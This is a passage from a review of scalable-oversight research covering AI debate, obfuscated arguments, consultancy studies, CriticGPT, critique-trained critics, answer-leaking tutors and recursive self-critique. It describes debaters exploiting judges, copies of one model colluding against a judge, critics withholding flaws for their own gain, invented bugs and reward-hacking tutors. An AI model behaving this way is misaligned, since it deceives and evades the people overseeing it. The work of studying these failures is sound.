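1. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each of them.
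3. The prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one that the judge can check.

The estimator can win without finding the flaw. Suppose the prover offers 100 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is false, though neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true. If we treat the steps as independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. To win, the prover has to point to a step where 99% is wrong, but it can't, because it is no better than the estimator at telling the false step from the others.

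A dishonest estimator could use the same trick against an honest prover. If all 100 steps are true and the estimator still gives each one 99%, the conclusion's probability again falls to 37%. Each estimate is wrong by only one percentage point, which is too little for the prover to expose easily.

So the method protects an honest prover only if small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much, a property the paper calls stability. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten independent measurements, any six of which would be enough. If each measurement has a 90% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 99.8% chance. Lowering each measurement's chance to 80% lowers the conclusion's to about 97%. If the conclusion needed all ten, the same change would lower its chance from 35% to 11%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, given stability, an honest debater can win with about as much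 computation as its opponent uses.

How often this helps depends on how many real arguments are stable. A diagnosis supported by several separate tests might well be. A long deduction in which each line depends on the one before is not stable in its plain form, so the prover would have to find an argument with some redundancy.

In comments on this line of work, Irving adds that besides stability, the prover must know how to answer correctly the claims that come up. Otherwise, he explains, one could rewrite a problem in algebraic form so that it always had plenty of independent evidence, and it would count as stable without being any easier to debate. The two debaters also need similar abilities and the same rules of thumb, which in practice means using the same model or very similar ones. Irving thinks a much stronger prover could make arguments that it could navigate but the estimator could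 not defend against. He also thinks it helps if the estimator can see the prover's reasoning or the material the prover is working from.

### Judges who question one model, and judges who watch two

Experiments with real judges mostly compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Consultancy results therefore give a reasonable estimate of how well a weak judge can do by questioning a persuasive model without an opponent's help.

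In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about stories that only the experts could read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between human experts and 74% after consultancies with a single human expert, even though the debates were about a third shorter. The study also tested AI experts, which argued less skilfully than the human ones at the time. Debate worked better with the more skilled experts, while consultancy worked worse. This suggests that a judge's questions lose value as the model answering them becomes more persuasive, which is a bad sign for questioning a model without an opposing debater.

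Two studies from 2024 used language models as the experts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan and colleagues, used the same kind of reading task. Human judges who could not see the story were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time with debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their accuracy rose when the debaters were optimised to be more persuasive.

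In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but results were mixed on tasks where everyone had the same information, such as mathematics. When the models could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debates than in consultancies.

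In the reading tasks, the debaters' main advantage was that they could quote the story, and the judge could check the quotations. A judge assessing a hard proof has no similar way to check it. So the larger gains show that an opponent is good at finding the right passage, but they are weaker evidence about whether an opponent helps with reasoning that the judge cannot follow. None of these studies gave the debaters frozen copies to question, so none tested Barnes and colleagues' rule.

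More recent results are mixed. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that debate beat consultancy by about 10% when people judged disputed claims, including claims about COVID-19. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reports a benefit. A July 2026 research update on training models through debate games reports more accurate proposals, but also "judge hacking", in which the debaters learn to exploit the judge. In November 2026, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *[Research Note] Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, reported that debate gave a judge little or no help in spotting sabotaged AI research.

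Irving thinks that experiments since the original work, both successes and failures, have been too small or too weak in other ways to detect obfuscated arguments. If he is right, a good score in a debate experiment may mean only that no debater tried obfuscated arguments, which are in theory the most dangerous strategy.

### Irving and Yudkowsky

In August 2026 Irving, now chief scientist of the alignment organisation Resolution, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of current plans for making advanced AI safe, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. They began by each stating beliefs that the other might reject, while the other held up a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. According to gustaf's transcript of the recording (*Transcript*, 2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman AI was more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them,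 and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that playing AI systems off against each other stops working once they are intelligent enough to coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. This objection applies directly to debate, because two debaters could then act as one agent and show the judge only the disagreement they wanted her to see.

Irving disagrees, but not because he thinks debate already works. Debate is meant to be a shortcut through an enormous process of human-style reasoning. In his written comments, he separates the question of whether that process would reach safe conclusions if carried out in full from the question of whether training by debate produces a model that behaves as the full process would. If people make systematic errors, the full process will go wrong, and even a perfect debate would reproduce the mistake. Irving hopes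 that better protocols can resist some kinds of human error. He is concerned about companies that plan to use such methods to check safety research done by AI, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

The two positions conflict most over who the debaters should be. Irving's theory needs two debaters of similar ability that know the same things, and the easiest way to get them is to use two copies of one model. But two copies could also most easily coordinate in the way Yudkowsky describes. A defender of debate could reply that training rewards each copy only when the other loses. Whether that is enough to prevent coordination depends on whether a very capable model ends up trying to win, and theorems about PSPACE or NEXP don't show whether it will.

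### What a cooperative questioner lacks

In the loop of draft, challenge, answer and revision, the critic usually gains nothing by finding a flaw, and the generator loses nothing by giving a vague reply. If the generator contradicts its claim that the price is unchanged but doesn't revise the claim, the exchange may end there. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to look for flaws and a judge who rules on them. The opponent would show the judge the contradiction, and the generator would lose.

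The debate reward is for winning rather than for being right, so a debater can benefit from using an ambiguous word or an argument that nobody can untangle. A critic with no stake in the outcome has no reason to use either. The frozen copy is also useful without a contest. Before a cooperative critic says which part of an answer it doubts, it can ask a copy of the generator what "unchanged" means, and then hold the generator to that reply.

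## Written critique and critiques of critiques

Most research on critics uses stated critiques, either to help a person judge an answer or to help the generator revise it.

### Helping people find flaws

In their 2022 experiment, Saunders and colleagues gave people a passage, a question about one aspect of it and a summary meant to answer the question. The readers had to write down every flaw they could find in the summary. In half of the conditions, they also saw up to eight critiques from a model trained to write them, and could adopt or edit any. With this help they found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

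The readers might have accepted whatever the model suggested, since they edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. To check this, the researchers included summaries in which a human writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Readers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the quality of the criticisms hardly fell.

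Readers found a flaw in 54% of the model's own summaries unaided and in 78% with the help of critiques, which also lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. There was no answer key to show which rating was more accurate. The task was also fairly easy, taking people ten minutes at most, so the experiment doesn't show that critiques help with work a person couldn't check alone.

### Seeing a flaw and explaining it

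A critic can only pass on the flaws it is able to put into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities of the same model. Each measure starts from answers that the model wrote to the same question:

- **Generating**: how good is an answer picked at random?
- **Discriminating**: how good is the better of two answers, according to the model's own score for whether each contains a flaw?
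- **Critiquing**: how good is the better of two answers if the model criticises both and a person picks the one with the less serious valid criticism?

Suppose random answers are right 60% of the time, answers chosen by the model's scores 75%, and answers chosen using its critiques 68%. The seven-point gap between discriminating (75%) and critiquing (68%) means the model can tell that some answers are bad but cannot give a person a usable reason why.

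The researchers found this kind of gap for summaries, and it did not shrink in larger models. For addition and multiple-choice reading questions, models did better at critiquing than at discriminating. The researchers suspect this is because the critiquing measure uses an outside checker to throw out false criticisms, while the discriminating measure has no such check.

A model may leave a flaw unreported for several reasons. It may rely on a cue that is not an argument, such as the writing style of someone who often makes mistakes, without having found a mistake in this summary. Its training may also limit it. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate criticisms people had written, so it was unlikely to raise a flaw that no person would have written down. If a developer penalises false alarms, a critic has a reason to keep quiet when it is unsure. A critic could also stay silent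 because it gains something if people accept the answer. The measured gap doesn't distinguish these cases.

Questions could help with some of them. A critic that suspects a particular step but can't say why can still ask about it. But if the suspicion comes only from the writing style, the critic has no particular step to ask about.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on OpenAI's GPT-4, as follows:

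1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT wrote, and describes the bug.
2. The contractor rates several critiques of the altered code.
3. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the critic on these ratings.

Raters who already know about a real bug can check whether a critique has found it, which gives some protection against a critic that only learns to sound convincing. Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse.

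Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT also caught more planted bugs than the contractors did, although they typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues point out that other people could probably do better than these contractors.

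CriticGPT also invented bugs, and it raised trivial objections more often than the human reviewers did. These problems are hard to remove because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. The researchers could adjust the balance between finding real bugs and reporting false ones by generating 28 candidate critiques and giving longer ones a larger or smaller bonus, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training. Without this selection step, CriticGPT was more cautious, and on the naturally occurring bugs it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT.

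Contractors using CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented bugs, partly because they deleted some of its comments. They still reported more false or trivial problems than contractors without it, so some of the critic's mistakes got past them. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that reviewers with CriticGPT's help did better than unaided ones 60% of the time, and that the company was starting to build such critics into its training.

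In another test, the critic looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it found a problem, a reviewer who could see its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time. This gap probably overstates how many real flaws the critic found, since invented flaws may have persuaded some reviewers.

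More recent critics can check work while the generator is still writing. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) trained a small verifier to check each step of answers that combine facts from several passages. When a step fails, the verifier identifies the error and suggests a fix. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.8 points across three tests. When generators checked their own steps instead, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. The tests somewhat favoured the verifier, because the researchers had removed questions without the kind of clear chain of evidence it was trained to check.

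### Rewarding critiques that lead to better answers

CriticGPT earned its reward for critiques that people rated highly. A more direct reward is whether the generator's next answer is right. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for programming problems, where automatic tests can decide:

1. The generator writes a program.
2. The critic writes several different critiques of it.
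3. The generator revises the program separately for each critique.
4. The tests show which revised programs work.
5. Training makes the critic more likely to write critiques like those that led to working programs.

The generator itself doesn't change. Before this stage, the critic learned to imitate critiques that a model had written with the test results in view, but it saw no test results in the final evaluation. These are the results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, where the generator initially solved 7.88%. The last two columns are shares of all problems:

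| Critic | Solved after revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After imitation training only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| After reinforcement learning, five rounds | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% |

In one round, GPT-4o fixed slightly more programs than the trained critic, but the trained critic did better overall because it broke fewer correct ones. It broke 0.85% of all programs. Since only 7.88% were correct to begin with, it broke about 11% of the correct programs, while fixing about 5% of the wrong ones. At those rates, the critic would lower the accuracy of any generator that was already right more than about a third of the time.

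The rates were quite different on an easier set of problems, where the generator started at 77.8%. The critic fixed about 11% of the wrong programs and broke about 2% of the right ones, for a gain of one percentage point. It also raised the score of a stronger generator, GPT-4o, from 20.6% to 25.5% on CodeContests after five rounds.

This critic tells the generator what to do. Each critique lists the program's strengths and weaknesses, suggests changes and gives a verdict. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such detail matters, using problems that a small model still failed in all four attempts after ordinary reinforcement learning. The model solved 7.1% of them when told only that its solution was incorrect, 6.9% when also given the right answer, and 55.4% when given a step-by-step critique of its solution.

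The comparison doesn't separate finding the mistake from correcting it, because a step-by-step critique can do both. It is also odd that the right answer made no difference, since the model could have copied it. Perhaps the instructions or the scoring discouraged copying.

The researchers then used these kinds of feedback to train the generator, using a method called Critique-GRPO. The model tries a problem, revises its failed attempts after reading the feedback, and learns from both the first attempts and the revisions. The differences between the kinds of feedback were now much smaller. Average accuracy on eight tests was 44.6% after training with the bare signal, 45.3% with the right answer included, and 47.1% with full critiques. The best comparable method without such feedback reached 42.7%. When the researchers introduced the method's parts one at a time, adding critiques accounted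 for only 0.6 points of the improvement. The largest step, 3.1 points, came from giving extra weight to correct revisions that the model had considered unlikely.

The paper also offers a theoretical reason why locating an error could help so much. Suppose a solution has five steps with ten options for each. A model that is told only whether the whole solution is right may have to try 100,000 combinations. If a critic reliably points to the first wrong step each time, the model needs at most about 50 tries. If the critic also supplies the right step, it needs about five. A question that points to the wrong step without correcting it would get most of this benefit, provided the critic can locate the error.

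### What a critic limited to questions would learn

If Xie and colleagues' critic could only ask questions but was trained with the same reward, a question that gave away the correction would usually earn more than an open one. Training would therefore encourage the critic to leak answers unless the designer penalised leakage.

Researchers have seen this happen with AI tutors. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor model to help a simulated student, played by another model, with mathematics problems. The tutor earned a reward for how often the student solved the problem afterwards, minus a penalty if a judge model found the conversation poor teaching, for instance because the tutor gave away the solution:

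| Tutor | Gain in student's solve rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| No reward for solving | 7.6 points | 3.4% |

The results with a penalty are fairly encouraging for questioning, since the student improved by 21 points even when the tutor rarely gave the solution away. But some of that gain may have come from the extra work the student did during the conversation, and the tutor could give hints as well as ask questions.

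Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to remove the tutor's incentive to give away solutions. After the conversation, the student attempts a new version of the problem and can see only its own side of the conversation, so a solution that the tutor stated no longer helps directly. But without a separate rule against it, the tutor still gave away solutions in 61% of conversations, and the student improved just as much. The researchers' explanation is that training doesn't remove a behaviour that isn't penalised. A student could also keep access to a solution by repeating it in its own words. The researchers therefore kept an explicit rule that gives a fixed penalty to any conversation in which the tutor gives away the solution or says something false.

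A questioning critic could use a similar test. The system would hide the critic's questions before the generator revised its answer, leaving only the task and the generator's replies. A reply like "120, then 96" would still help, but a bare "Yes" to a leaking question would not. The system would also need a rule against leaking, because the generator could repeat the leaked answer in its reply, as in "Yes, it falls 4%."

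To limit leakage, *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) reduces a science tutor's reward when it uses key terms, such as "photosynthesis", before the student does. *PEARL* (2026) uses a model to judge the whole conversation, with leakage as one of several criteria. *IntelliAsk* (2026) trains a model to ask critical questions about research, but the reward comes from a model of human ratings, so a question can score well without improving the research.

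*Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) comes closer to testing which reward works better. It trains a model to ask users what an ambiguous request about a data table means. One version is rewarded for asking useful questions and for not asking any when the request is already clear, while others are rewarded only if the final database query is correct. The results favoured rewarding the questions, but the researchers trained each version only once and for different lengths of time.

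None of these systems is quite a questioning critic trained on whether another model's answer improves. The tutors are the closest, but they are meant to teach, so they have more reason to withhold a correction than a critic that serves a user.

### Three kinds of recursion

Questioning and criticism can both be repeated on their own results, but "recursive" can then mean three different things. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Socratic Questioning*, have a model split a question into sub-questions when it is not confident of the answer. It answers those, splitting them further if necessary, and uses the results to answer the original question. Debate can narrow a dispute to one sub-claim. Recursive critique instead examines the last critique. In the price example, these look as follows:

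| Kind of recursion | Next step | What remains to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a question | Ask for 20% of 100, then for 20% of 120 | How to combine the answers |
| Narrowing a dispute | Agree that the price reaches 120, then argue about the cut | Whether 20% of 120 is 20 or 24 |
| Critiquing a critique | Check the claim that the price falls 4% because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | Whether the objection to the first answer is sound |

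Splitting usually requires an answer to every part, so a mistake in one part can make the whole answer wrong. With narrowing, the judge only has to check the disputed part, but the debaters have to choose the right part to dispute. A chain of critiques may never reach an error that the first critique missed, unless a later critic goes back to the original answer.

### Is each critique easier to judge than the last?

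Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, hope that a judge who can't assess an answer may still be able to assess a critique further along the chain. (This is a different group from the Wen and colleagues who studied misleading answers.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Checking a piece of work is easier than producing it.
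2. A critique is itself a piece of work.
3. So checking a critique is easier than producing one.
4. The same holds for a critique of that critique, and so on.
5. So a judge who can't check the answer may be able to check a later critique.

Reading a whole mathematical proof may be hard, but a judge given the critique "step 6 divides by zero" knows where to look. The critique "I found no mistakes" helps much less, because checking it may mean reading the whole proof again. Critiques therefore help the judge most when they point to a specific flaw.

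The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Even if checking a critique is easier than writing it, checking the critique may still be harder than checking the original answer, because a critique of a simple answer can be difficult.

Wen and colleagues first tested the idea with 32 people and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered the questions. Others read two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Others then read two critiques as well as the two original answers, and did the same. The final column of the table shows a vote among several critiques that together took about as much effort as one critique of critiques:

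| Task | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every stage, and people generally became more confident. On most tasks they also took less time. But the advantage over the vote averages only 1.6 points, or about one question out of 64, so much of the improvement seems to come from combining several people's work. A third level of critique, tested on two of the tasks, added four more correct answers in English and two in mathematics.

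The second experiment is closer to supervision, because AI models wrote the answers and critiques, and they did better on the questions than the people who judged them. The models were two versions of Qwen2.5, with about 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. These are the accuracies:

| Test and model | AI answers | Person alone | Person reads AI answers | Also reads critiques | Also reads critiques of critiques |
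|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People nearly always did better than the AI output they were judging, which is a good sign for oversight. Most of their improvement came from reading two AI answers. Adding critiques helped in three of the four cases, and adding critiques of those critiques hurt in three. The changes at the last level were only one to five questions, so the experiment can't show whether adding levels of critique had stopped helping.

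The researchers left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. The questions it always got wrong, where every answer and critique is likely to contain the same mistake, are among the most important for oversight.

Their experiments with models alone show how serious this problem could be. When Qwen2.5 14B read two wrong answers, its critique reached the right answer 1.1% of the time, and critiques at later levels did so less than 2% of the time. For Gemma 2 9B, the figure fell from 13.6% at the first level to 2.7% at the third. When exactly one of the two inputs was right, Qwen reached the right answer only 52–56% of the time.

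Suppose that out of 100 questions, two sampled answers are both right on 60, only one is right on 20, and both are wrong on 20. A random choice between the two answers is right 70% of the time. A critic with Qwen's accuracy (98.4% when both answers are right, 55.5% when one is, and 1.1% when neither is) raises this only to about 70.4%. More levels of critique won't help with the 20 questions where both answers are wrong unless a step in the chain introduces a different answer. These were small models by current standards, and newer critics may be much better at choosing between answers, but the problem of shared errors doesn't depend on model size.

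In both human experiments, each judge could see the question, the original answers and all earlier critiques. The experiments therefore don't test a judge who sees only the end of the chain, which long or very technical work might require. In the price example, such a judge could confirm that 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96 but not that this was the right calculation. Judges who read everything keep the context, but the amount of text grows at every level.

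In recursive reward modelling, an older proposal, people first train an assistant on a task they can judge, such as criticising code. They then use its help to judge a harder task, train another model on those judgements, and repeat. At each step they judge the work itself rather than only the last critique. Saunders and colleagues suggest that people could train critics of critics in this way. McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT as only the first step, and say they don't know when a second step would be useful.

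### A statement or a question for the judge

None of these studies compares whether critiques or questions help a judge more. Saunders and colleagues tested only critiques, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that a single critique may be much weaker than an exchange such as consultancy or debate.

A stated critique gives the judge a claim to check, especially if the critic attaches it to a particular passage, as CriticGPT does. The judge can also hold the critic responsible if the claim is false. A question gives the judge something to check only if the generator's reply is definite, such as "120, then 96".

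A stated critique can mislead a judge more directly than a question can, because the judge may believe in a bug that the critic invented. A question can still mislead by presupposing something false, or by drawing a fluent but wrong explanation from the generator. If the critic asks about a harmless detail and gets a good reply, the judge may also trust the rest of the answer too much.

A written critique shows what the critic can find, but questions reveal more about the generator because its replies show whether it can support its answer and stay consistent. The judge would lose most of this evidence if the critic stated the correction first, so the critic could begin with questions, then describe the suspected error and quote the replies that support its critique.
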